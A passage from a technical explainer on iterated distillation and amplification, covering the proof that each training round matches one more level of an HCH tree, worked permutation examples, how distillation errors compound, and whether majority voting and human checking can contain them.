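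*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a smaller replication that ran two other models on 20 questions per condition, found no benefit from a second level. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0 alone, 42.1 at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2, while Kimi K2 scored 86.6, 60 and 55. DeepSeek's zero exaggerates the gain from the first level, because Wang found that the model had worked out the answers but put them in long explanations that the scoring did not accept. On an easy search task, depth 2 raised DeepSeek's average time from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 and cut its accuracy from 100% to 70%. When asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek once ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The four models in these two studies date from 2025, and newer ones may handle the programming environment better.

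Training can make a model better at recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) trained small models to make calls and return answers, with each call seeing only its own subtask. One task was to decide whether a player can force a win on a 4×4 Go board. This has the same form as the quantified formula, since the player needs a move such that for every reply there is another good move, and so on. Each call handles one position, so the recursion goes as deep as the search requires.

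On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced the entire search 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model of the same size that wrote everything in one chain of thought. When the searches were longer than any in training, the rates fell to 38.5% and 1.0%. The difference almost disappeared when the models only had to name the winner on positions like those in training, where they scored 99.2% and 96.9%. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut on such a small board.

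They also prove that depth matters when a model can see only a limited amount of text at once. If that limit is polynomial, recursion of a fixed depth is enough to solve problems in PSPACE, and unlimited depth extends this to exponential-time problems. The fixed-depth result doesn't apply to HCH, because the model can replace its working text and continue for an exponentially long time, while each person in HCH has only an hour or a day.

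Part of the benefit of recursion in such experiments comes from hiding earlier text from the model, regardless of depth. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared recursion with a single chain of thought on the same tasks. When the test problems resembled the training problems, chain of thought caught up once it had enough data. On problems only modestly longer than those in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate. A model that sees all the earlier steps may learn, for instance, to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training, a habit that a model shown only its own subtask cannot pick up. A recursive system can therefore beat an ordinary one even on tasks where a second level would add nothing, so measuring the benefit of depth requires comparing one level with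 the next.

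## Why each round should add one level of depth

Each round of IDA is supposed to add one level of consultation, whether or not that level helps with a given task, so that after n rounds the model answers as a tree of depth n would. This follows from four premises by a short proof. Several plausible versions of the loop violate one of these premises, and the model then matches a different tree or no tree at all.

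### The claim and its proof

The premises are:

1. A_0 answers every question as H would alone.
2. In amplification, H receives a question, puts up to b subquestions to the current model, one at a time, and then answers.
3. Distillation is exact. On every question that arises, A_n gives the same answer as H working with A_(n−1).
4. H acts the same way whenever the question and the answers received so far are the same.

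The conclusion is that A_n answers exactly as HCH_n does, for every n.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds for n = 0, and that if it holds after n rounds, it also holds after n + 1. The case n = 0 is the first premise, since HCH_0 is H alone.

For the next step, suppose that A_(n−1) and HCH_(n−1) give the same answers. Hand a question Q to two copies of H, one who can consult the model A_(n−1) and one who can consult the tree HCH_(n−1). So far both have seen only Q, so by the fourth premise they ask the same first subquestion. The model and the tree return the same answer to it. The two copies have again seen the same things, so they ask the same second subquestion, and so on. After at most b subquestions, both copies stop and give the same final answer. The copy with the tree has given HCH_n's answer, by definition. The copy with the model has given the answer that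 A_n learns to reproduce. In symbols:

A_n(Q) = H(Q, A_(n−1)) = H(Q, HCH_(n−1)) = HCH_n(Q)

The first equality is exact distillation, the second is the argument about the two copies, and the third is the definition of the tree.

The proof doesn't require any of the answers to be correct. If HCH_5 gets a question wrong, A_5 gets it wrong in the same way. The proof also doesn't cover what happens inside the model, so it establishes only behavioural equivalence.

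### Powers of a permutation

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper shows the induction at work. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each of 64 items to one of 64 places, with no two items going to the same place, like a fixed way of shuffling cards. The k-th power, σᵏ(x), is where item x ends up after k applications of the rule. Christiano and colleagues used a short program in place of the human, with two rules for splitting a question:

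σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Applying the rule 12 times is the same as applying it six times and then six times again. Applying it 13 times takes one more step at the end. H can look up any single step σ(x) without the model, and the answer is always correct. H therefore needs no help from the model with second and third powers, because their halves are single steps. For every higher power, H needs two answers from the model.

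The 13th power takes seven people. Write x₃ for where x is after three steps, x₆ for where it is after six, and so on:

```
σ¹³(x): ask for x₆, then for x₁₂, then take one step
├── σ⁶(x) = x₆
│   ├── σ³(x)  = x₃
│   └── σ³(x₃) = x₆
└── σ⁶(x₆) = x₁₂
    ├── σ³(x₆) = x₉
    └── σ³(x₉) = x₁₂
```

The four people at the bottom finish unaided, so the tree has depth two, and A_2 should be the first model that can answer.

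Suppose H replies "?" when stuck, much as the program does when the answers it receives are inconclusive. A_0 can give third powers but replies "?" to anything higher. In the first round, H answers a question about a sixth power correctly by asking A_0 for two third powers, and A_1 learns to give that answer at once. When H receives a question about the 13th power, it asks A_0 for a sixth power, gets "?" and replies "?" too. A_1 learns to give that reply, which is also what HCH_1 would say. In the second round, H answers the 13th-power question by asking A_1 for σ⁶(x), which is x₆, then for σ⁶(x₆), which is x₁₂, and taking one more step. A_2 learns the result. H doesn't ask about third powers in this round because A_1 can give sixth powers directly.

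Each round roughly doubles the highest power within reach, which is 2ⁿ⁺² − 1 for A_n:

| Model | Matching tree | Highest power | People in the tree for that power | Calls H makes to the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_0 | HCH_0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A_1 | HCH_1 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| A_2 | HCH_2 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| A_3 | HCH_3 | 31 | 15 | 2 |
| A_4 | HCH_4 | 63 | 31 | 2 |

The example also shows why H has to ask the subquestions one at a time. H cannot ask where x₆ goes before learning what x₆ is. Ought's *recursive amplification*, a tutorial that applies the same idea to language models, runs the subquestions in parallel. This is faster, but the answer to one subquestion can't influence the choice of the next.

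### Which questions have to match

The third premise requires exactness only on "every question that arises". For A_2 to match HCH_2 on the 13th power, A_1 has to be right about sixth powers and A_0 about third powers. A_0's answer for the 13th power doesn't matter, because nobody uses it. In general, each model has to match its tree on the questions H will put to it in the next round, and the final model has to match its tree on the questions the developers care about.

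The simplest way to arrange this is to train every model on the same set of questions, which includes all their subquestions. With this in mind, Christiano and colleagues gave equal probability to five ranges of powers, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63, and drew evenly within each. These ranges are exactly the powers that first become answerable at depths zero, one, two, three and four, respectively. If they had drawn evenly from 2 to 63, over half the questions would have concerned the 32nd power or higher, and only about 3% would have concerned second and third powers, on which all the other answers depend.

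Nobody can list the subquestions for a transit system in advance. Christiano and colleagues say the designer might start from the questions they care about and would then have to construct a suitable distribution.

### What a round costs

According to Christiano and colleagues, each iteration performs only one step of decomposition. H asks the current model, with no further levels below it. Producing a training answer therefore takes one person's work and at most b calls to the model, no matter how deep a tree the answer represents.

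In a tree of depth ten where each person asks ten questions, answering one question takes about 11.1 billion people. If developers need a million training questions at each stage, a number chosen only for illustration, then reaching A_10 takes 11 million answers from H, with a million to train A_0 and a million for each of the ten rounds. It also takes 100 million calls to models. The 11 million answers are about a thousandth of the human work the tree needs for a single question. Using the full tree to produce even one round's training set would take a million times as much human work as using it to answer one question.

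To reduce the human work further, Christiano and colleagues record H's choices and train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ then produces the training answers for A. In their experiments, each amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both A and H′, and they used each answer about ten times in training. Producing an answer therefore took about as much computation as training on it, so the whole procedure needed roughly twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on ready-made answers.

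Much of this saving comes from storing results. A table could do the same for a single permutation. It would hold 3,968 answers, one for each combination of 64 starting items and 62 powers from 2 to 63. Filling in the low powers first takes at most three lookups per answer, or fewer than 12,000 in all. Programmers call this dynamic programming. Christiano and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's successors and related methods as versions of it in which a network replaces the table. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* suggests that a tree of real people could similarly save every answer H gives and reuse it whenever the same question comes up.

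A table helps only with questions that recur exactly. There are about 10⁸⁹ permutations of 64 items, so no table could cover them all, and questions about buses in different cities are seldom identical. The network has to answer at once for permutations it has never seen. The compute per round stays constant only if one call to A_10 takes no more compute than one call to A_0, and the proof rests on the unproven assumption that such a model exists.

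### What H has to be like

The fourth premise places a strict condition on the human. It rules out anyone who is more careful on some days than others, or who trusts answers more after hearing that they come from a late round of training.

If H's answers vary at random, A_n can still match HCH_n in probability, giving each answer as often as HCH_n would, provided that every call to the model draws a fresh answer. The probabilities would no longer match if the model always returned its most likely answer. Suppose H alone gets a certain question right 80% of the time, and H's strategy is to ask three helpers and take the majority answer. With three independent human helpers, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If A_0 always returns H's most common answer, all three calls agree and the result is always right, so the model outperforms the tree rather than matching it.

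H might also change over the months of training, perhaps by learning to ask better questions. A_n then matches a tree with a different version of H at each level. The H of the last round is at the top and consults the H of the round before, and so on down to the H who trained A_0. Improvements in H's methods would reach the lower levels only if the developers ran more rounds.

The same reasoning applies when H′ replaces H. The model can then match a tree of copies of H′, which resembles HCH only as far as H′ predicts H correctly. The answers that H′ must respond to also change as A improves, so Christiano and colleagues kept updating H′ throughout training.

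### Starting from a random model

Under the first premise, the loop starts with a model that already imitates H. In practice, training begins with random weights and takes one stage to reach A_0. Counting that stage as the first round doesn't change the process, but n rounds then give HCH_(n−1) instead of HCH_n. With two subquestions per person, that means 2ⁿ − 1 people instead of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

For many questions, the starting model doesn't matter. H never asks the random model about third powers, so the first trained model gets them right. The next model gets sixth powers right, and the one after that gets 13th powers right. If H's consultation on a question ends within d levels, A_d gives the same answer as HCH_d, whatever model the loop started from.

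The starting model matters when the consultation doesn't end by itself. Hugh repeated whatever answer the machine gave him about the bridge, so if the random model happened to output "yes", he would answer "yes" too, and every later model would copy that answer. If the loop started from a proper imitation of Hugh working alone, every model would instead give his unaided opinion. Several machines satisfy the definition of HCH, and for questions like this one, which of them training produces depends on the starting model.

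### More than one level per round

Developers could add more than one level per round. For example, if H can consult human helpers who each consult the model, the amplified system is Amplify(H, Amplify(H, A)). By the same induction, each round then adds two levels, and A_n matches HCH_(2n). With m levels per round, A_n matches HCH_(mn).

The price is more work for every training question. For a tree of depth ten with ten questions per person:

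| Levels per round | Rounds needed | People per training question | Model calls per training question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 11,111 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,111,111,111 | 10,000,000,000 |

The last row is close to running the whole tree, with A_0 in place of the people at the bottom. Adding one level per round requires the least work by far but the most distillations. The number of distillations doesn't matter while distillation is exact, but if each one loses something, there is a case for fewer rounds with more work in each.

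### Training without separate rounds

Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at the same time instead of finishing A_1 before training A_2. The first had H answer questions with the current model's help and recorded H's choices. The second trained H′ on those records. The third used H′ and the current model to answer more questions, and the fourth trained the model on those answers. For the helpers, they used a running average of the model over about 1,000 training batches instead of its latest version, and this seemed to make training more stable.

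A model trained in this way has no round number, so the claim that A_n answers as HCH_n doesn't directly apply to it, but part of the induction still holds. Once the model is reliably right about third powers, H′ answers every question about sixth powers correctly, provided that H′ imitates H correctly. If the model learns these answers and doesn't forget the third powers, the answers it is trained on for the 13th power also become correct. At any moment, the model may match a deep tree on some questions and a shallow one on others. In the experiment, accuracy rose first on the low powers and last on the high ones.

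Training in separate rounds and training continuously can give different results. Suppose that H always says the opposite of what the model says. With separate rounds, the answer flips each round, just as it does in HCH_n when n increases by one. With continuous training, let p be the model's probability of answering "yes". H then says "yes" with probability 1 − p, and training moves p towards that value. So p falls when it is above 0.5 and rises when it is below, and with small enough steps it settles at 0.5. The original, unlimited definition of HCH requires this probability for such an H, but no finite tree produces it.

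### Amplification that does not build a tree

The second premise describes only one way of helping H, which Christiano and colleagues call delegation. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Liam Donovan asked whether every amplification procedure approximates HCH to depth n at step n. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said no and gave two counterexamples (*All of Liam Donovan's Comments + Replies*).

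In the first, H may ask only one helper one question. The induction still works, but with b = 1 the tree is a chain of n + 1 people, and a task can need many more rounds. Suppose that, for the permutation, H may still ask three questions but only one of them can go to the model. H can then take two single steps and leave the rest to the model. A_0 reaches the third power as before, A_1 the fifth and A_2 the seventh. Each round adds two to the power instead of doubling it, so the 63rd power takes 30 rounds instead of four.

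A chain can still do more than one person. In Ought's version, each worker has 15 minutes and receives the problem, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. With three workers, this is

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first, starting from nothing, and the other two revise what they receive. Ought considers this much more powerful than a single worker because it allows potentially very many steps of thinking, sketching and revising. If the workers can also use pointers to stored data, a long enough chain could in principle carry out any computation. But eleven workers have under three hours of working time in total, while a tree of the same depth with ten questions per person has over 300,000 years.

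In Shah's other counterexample, amplification gives H more facts each round and no helpers. After n rounds, the model would imitate one person who has read n batches of facts. The earlier models play no part in producing that person's answer, so training could have skipped every round before the last. The induction therefore doesn't apply, and the result doesn't resemble HCH.

The conclusion also depends on the method of distillation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications, developers would use the amplified system to score the model's answers and train the model to get high scores. A_n would then give the answer that H, with the help of A_(n−1), rates most highly, which could be one that H and the helpers would never have written. The same kind of induction would match A_n to a finite version of max-HCH, not to HCH_n.

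### The "arbitrarily capable" learner

In the comment where he asked about amplification procedures in general, Donovan also wrote that an agent trained by the 2018 paper's procedure is unlikely to have an internal structure that looks like a tree. But his "potentially incorrect" impression was that its capabilities at step x are identical to those of an HCH tree of depth x, "if the underlying learning system is arbitrarily capable". Shah replied, "That sounds right to me."

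Donovan's condition satisfies the third premise, because an arbitrarily capable learner can reproduce any answers that developers train it on, however much consultation went into them. A weaker learner might manage this for three rounds and fail on the fourth, and from then on H would be combining wrong answers. The condition does not satisfy the other premises. If H could ask only one question, even the most capable learner possible would match only a chain. It also could not learn how H answers a kind of question that never appeared in training, unless it could infer this from the other questions.

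Even a perfect learner may not improve from round to round. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* describes a Go-playing network that roughly satisfies the induction's premises but gets better only up to a point as it runs for longer. The network is recurrent, so it feeds its internal state back into itself and can run for any number of steps. With exact imitation, the first trained network jumps ahead 100 steps, and after a further run of 200, the next one jumps ahead 300. If the moves stop improving after 250 steps, the second trained network captures the last of the improvement. Each later network matches a longer run, as the induction implies, but plays no better.

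Yudkowsky contrasts this with AlphaGo, where the number of levels added is much less exact. The network learns some but not all of what a short search discovers about winning moves. Putting the network back into the search makes the search stronger than before, but still weaker than the longer and wider search it approximates. He concludes that when there is no game result to learn from, amplification works only to the extent that the thing being amplified could become very smart given unlimited time. He thinks a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano might meet this condition, but he understood that the training scheme allows each copy only a day, because nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month.

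Christiano replies that even people with little time will eventually reach good enough answers. This is a claim about H, and the induction can't support it, because the four premises also hold for a person who learns nothing from being consulted or from consulting others.

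## What happens when distillation is inexact

The proof that A_n gives the same answers as HCH_n depends on exact distillation, and no real training run is exact. A_n will sometimes give an answer that H, working with copies of A_(n−1), would not have given. In the next round, H may rely on that answer, and the mistake then becomes part of the training data for A_(n+1).

### How errors add up

Suppose that, on any question H might ask, each new model fails to reproduce its teacher's answer with probability at most e. Suppose also that H needs all b subanswers to be right, in the sense that they match what the tree would have said, though the tree itself may be mistaken.

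Let E_n be an upper limit on the probability that A_n's answer differs from HCH_n's. A_0 has no helpers, so E_0 = e. A later model can go wrong because its own distillation slips, with probability at most e, or because one of the b subanswers behind its training answer was wrong, with probability at most b times E_(n−1). So

E_n = e + b·E_(n−1) = e(1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ)

The sum in brackets is the number of people in the tree, since a model can make an error at each position. With b = 2, n = 4 and e = 1%, there are 31 people and the bound is 31%. The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they were, the figure would be slightly lower, about 27%.

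| Branching factor b | Rounds n | People in the tree | Error rate e that keeps the bound at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 31 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 3 | 4 | 121 | 1 in 12,100 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 | 1 in 205,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 11,111 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10 | 10 | 11.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

Reaching error rates this low takes a lot of data. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines the error as the probability that student and teacher disagree on a question drawn from some distribution. When a perfect copy is possible, the number of questions needed grows as log(1/δ)/e, where e is the target error and δ is the probability that training misses that target. For an error of one in a million and δ = 1%, that is about 4.6 million questions, ignoring a constant factor. A student that errs on average once in a million questions still has a 1% chance of matching its teacher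 on all 4.6 million, and with fewer questions the chance of missing its errors would be higher. When no student can copy the teacher perfectly, the number of questions needed can be far higher.

### When the bound applies

The most demanding condition is that e must hold for the questions H actually asks. Training normally controls only the average error over the training questions. If developers drew powers of a permutation evenly from 2 to 63, second and third powers would come up so rarely that an average error of 1% could leave almost a third of those answers wrong. With the five equally likely ranges that Christiano and colleagues used, the same average error could leave at most 5% of the answers in any one range wrong. The average error puts no limit on the error rate for a kind of question that never appears in training.

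The condition covers only the questions that the ideal tree would ask. A wrong subanswer may lead H to ask a strange question that the model wasn't trained on, but the calculation has already counted that case as a failure. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, repeated questions count only once, so a tree whose branches prove the same lemma thousands of times has far fewer possible errors to count than people in it.

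The bound also depends on how many levels of consultation a question needs, and extra rounds beyond that depth don't raise it. Finding a 13th power takes two levels below H, so the answer depends only on the last three models. After a hundred rounds the bound is still 7e, for the seven people in that tree, and an error in A_5 no longer matters if later models got the same question right. The bridge question is different because Hugh always repeats the machine's answer. If one distillation turns a "yes" into a "no", every later model will also answer "no".

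If the models differ in accuracy, with error rates e_0 to e_n, the bound becomes

e_n + b·e_(n−1) + … + bⁿ·e_0

With b = 2 and n = 4, the bound counts A_0's error rate 16 times and A_4's only once. Developers therefore gain most by making the early models accurate, which also get the easiest questions. If A_0 errs on one question in 1,600 and the rate doubles each round until it reaches 1% for A_4, the bound is 5%, compared with 31% if every model had a 1% error rate.

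Adding several levels per round has a limited effect on the bound. Reaching depth four in two rounds lowers it from 31e to 21e, and reaching it in one round lowers it to 17e, because most of the possible slips are in the 16 calls to A_0, which every version makes. With b = 10, reaching depth four in one round lowers the bound only from 11,111e to 10,001e.

### A human who checks the answers

H doesn't have to accept everything the model returns. Suppose that a wrong subanswer spoils H's final answer only with probability r, because H often notices the mistake or turns out not to need the answer. As long as mistakes are rare enough to arrive one at a time, the recurrence becomes

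E_n = e + b·r·E_(n−1)

If each round of distillation adds an error of e, and a person splits each question into b subquestions and lets a fraction r of wrong answers through, the total error never exceeds e/(1 − br) as long as br is below 1, no matter how many rounds follow. With ten subquestions, the total stays below 2e if the person lets 5% of wrong answers through, but roughly doubles each round if they let 20% through.

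In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One commenter objected that a miscommunication at any level of the hierarchy could break the whole system. Another replied that H could check for errors by having helpers solve a problem in several different ways, then taking the majority answer or treating disagreement as a warning.

In the permutation task, H can check whether the model's answers are consistent. Suppose H asks where item x will be after six steps and gets the answer x₆. H takes one more step by hand and gets x₇. H then asks the model where σ(x), the item one step on from x, will be after six steps. The answer should also be x₇, and if it isn't, at least one of the model's two answers is wrong. Scattered mistakes seldom pass this test, because two wrong answers would have to be consistent by chance. But if the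 model has learned to take five steps whenever it is asked for six, its two answers will always be consistent and H won't detect the error.

For a transit system, H may lack even an imperfect check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses a similar problem in plans to have AI agents do alignment research. Many such tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgment of them is systematically flawed, so the paper predicts that the agents' output will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. It adds that people can draw overconfident conclusions even from correct pieces of work, which is a risk for H, who combines pieces in every round.

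### Asking three times and taking a vote

Christiano's own remedy is reliability amplification, which spends extra calls to the model on making an answer more dependable instead of more sophisticated. In its simplest form, H asks three copies and takes the majority answer. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

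If H does this for every subquestion, the recurrence becomes

E_n = e + b(3E_(n−1)² − 2E_(n−1)³)

The square makes a great difference when errors are small:

| Rounds n | b = 2, e = 1%, no vote | b = 2, e = 1%, vote | b = 10, e = 0.5%, no vote | b = 10, e = 0.5%, vote | b = 10, e = 1%, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 1.1% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
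| 4 | 31% | 1.1% | no limit | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 10 | no limit | 1.1% | no limit | 0.6% | 3.9% |

With voting, the error levels off as long as e is below a threshold, which is about 4.4% for b = 2 and 0.84% for b = 10. If e is far below the threshold, the error settles slightly above e, but just under the threshold it settles at about twice e. Above the threshold, voting only delays the growth in error. In the last column, the bound reaches 3.9% after ten rounds and passes 25% three rounds later. Voting requires three times as many model calls per training answer, but this factor doesn't multiply from round to round because H consults only the current model.

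Many of the questions IDA is meant for have no single right answer to vote on. Christiano's fuller version therefore has three copies discuss the problem, each propose one action, and mark every proposal they approve of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If one of the three copies has failed, this helps as long as the other two are at least somewhat better than chance at recognising a good proposal.

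Reliability amplification tries to make an agent fail less often by combining the answers of several copies, but it may not work well when a question has many good answers. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, no procedure can push the error rate below 1%. The discussion also takes time that the copies could have used to work on the problem, so each round of reliability amplification reduces ability somewhat, just as each round of ordinary amplification reduces reliability. Christiano hoped that combining the two could produce a net gain in both, which he considered plausible but far from certain.

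### Copies of one model share their mistakes

The 2.8% figure holds only if the three answers go wrong independently. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question will repeat any mistake all three times, so voting doesn't help. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so their answers can vary, but some mistakes come up on almost every attempt.

Suppose a model has a 10% error rate, with half the errors on questions it always gets wrong and the other half scattered at random over the rest. A majority vote of three answers then brings the error rate down to 5.8%, and more votes can't bring it below 5%. This isn't nearly enough for IDA, because with ten subquestions per person, the errors stop growing only if voting removes at least nine in ten of them, for the same reason that a human checker has to catch that many.

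Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote of three is right only 35% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. The right answer can win without a majority, since wrong answers often differ from one another. In one of the paper's data sets, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%.

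Recent measurements suggest that shared mistakes are normal on hard questions. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the majority answer from three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.38 on questions about what a video implies without showing, below the 78.54 of a single ordinary call. The same misreading, such as counting one person twice across two shots, turned up in at least two of the three runs. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that a vote over 64 samples lowered small models' accuracy on most problems in a difficult science test.

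Letting a model reason at length doesn't remove the problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

Developers could instead train several different models and have them vote, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models also tend to agree when they are wrong, and that the more accurate ones agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's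 Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Voting helps when attempts fail in different places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives this as the reason voting once raised accuracy on a test of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The case for voting in IDA therefore depends on whether H can split hard questions into pieces on which the model's remaining mistakes differ from one attempt to the next.

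### A million steps without an error

In late 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, found a task where this works almost perfectly. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models that wrote out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

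Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received a general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the chance that the right one first gets k votes ahead is

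1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, about what the model achieved when its answers were short, it would have practically no chance of finishing without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes on every move gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. In the actual run, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

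Voting could work only if mistakes were nearly independent, and they were. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. Still, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both are signs that the model has become confused. Discarding these answers mainly reduced shared mistakes. When the team checked what would have happened if the system had accepted longer answers and used a program to repair bad formatting, many more moves had wrong answers in both of the first two votes.

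The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each move has exactly one correct answer, so a program can count matching votes, and each call receives all the information it needs. The right answer was also far more likely than any wrong one. The prompt supplied the strategy, so no model had to decide how to split up the task, which is most of H's job in IDA. The calls formed a chain, and there was no distillation. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version, in which models recursively split a task in two and vote on both the split and the answers. They describe its early results on multiplying large numbers as promising, but leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps.

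### Can a student average out its teacher's errors?

The recurrence treats every wrong training answer as a wrong answer from the trained model, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose 10% of the amplified system's answers are wrong, but the mistakes follow no pattern. A network that has to fit millions of answers with a limited number of weights may learn the rule behind the correct 90% and ignore the rest. The trained model would then be more accurate than the amplified system, and random errors would not build up from round to round.

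Some theory supports this. *What Makes a Strong Model* (2026) studies linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the data. There, a deliberately limited student, such as one whose training stops early, can end up with a lower error than its teacher. The student learns the strong patterns and stops before it fits the weak ones, where much of the teacher's noise lies. This works only if the true pattern is among the strong ones. An earlier analysis, which *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarises, found that repeatedly training a model on its own outputs shrinks the weaker patterns further each time. This can reduce overfitting, but enough rounds would presumably also remove real patterns.

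Averaging has limits even when the errors are random. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that students became less accurate, and their accuracy less stable, as the noise in their teacher's probabilities increased. The argument for matching HCH_n also relies on the student staying close to its teacher. But according to *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a student that stays close keeps a similar generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, and has to depart from the teacher to reduce a large gap substantially.

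More importantly, no student can average out an error that follows a rule. Suppose again that A_1 takes five steps whenever H asks for six. To find a 13th power, H asks for six steps twice and adds one, so H always gets the 11th power instead. A_2 will learn this regular pattern easily. In the next round, H uses two of these answers to find the 27th power and gets the 23rd. In the round after that, H tries to find the 55th power and gets the 47th. The shortfall has grown from one step to two, four and then eight, even though every distillation after the first mistake was exact.

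### Drift over many rounds

A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* argued that small failures compound. Each model must recognise when a question lies outside what it was trained on. If model i fails to do so with probability p_i, the chance of getting through n levels without a failure is (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). At a constant failure rate of 1%, this chance is about 90% after ten levels and 37% after a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero. The chance stays above zero only if the failure rates shrink fast enough for their sum to remain finite. If they start at 1% and halve at each level, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

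The commenter doubted that developers could do this, because the range of questions widens as the models improve. Nobody can train A_3 to recognise the questions that will arise with A_10, since those questions don't exist yet. Training one model continuously on its own amplified answers would avoid the separate levels but might produce "drift", in which the system develops a culture of its own that looks stable until its abilities increase. The commenter compared this to game-playing programs, which often rely for a while on easy tricks when they train against themselves.

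A reply, apparently Christiano's, said that amplification has a dynamic of this sort but works differently. When a model is given an unfamiliar question, H breaks it into simpler pieces until they are familiar, rather than just passing it down to a weaker model. The reply still accepted that the distribution shifts as amplification proceeds, and that developers need a guarantee about questions they can't yet sample. It called this "clearly pretty hard", but significantly easier than the whole alignment problem.

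In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky asks how fast an imitation loses the original's good properties as it becomes less exact. He thinks this depends on how one measures the difference between them. If the imitation is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, and developers know that this is the only difference, most of the guarantees still hold. If they know only that people can't tell it from a human in conversation, they have no guarantee about anything people can't detect. If its outputs are only numerically close to the original's, he expects the guarantees to fail quickly when something is looking for weaknesses.

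The error rate e also measures the distance between the two systems, and it is strict enough for the recurrence to work. If H's answers are partly random, the equivalent is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of answers. When that distance is at most e for every question, the probability that H receives a different answer from the one the original would have given is also at most e. But e counts a different comma and a wrong bridge load equally. Two essays about a transit system will almost never match word for word, so on a literal count e would be close to 100% and the bound would be useless. Developers would have to ignore differences that don't affect what H does next, so they would need to know which differences matter.

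Yudkowsky also thinks it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a program that could beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and says his approach doesn't depend on it. He proposes having a more capable overseer examine the model's behaviour, and searching separately for situations where the model would do especially badly. According to the reply in the prize thread, wrong guesses are also acceptable as long as the model treats them as provisional and does nothing irreversible. On this view, developers can accept many departures from HCH_n if they can rule out the harmful ones, but ruling those out is a separate problem from keeping e small.

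## Experiments that train a model on amplified answers

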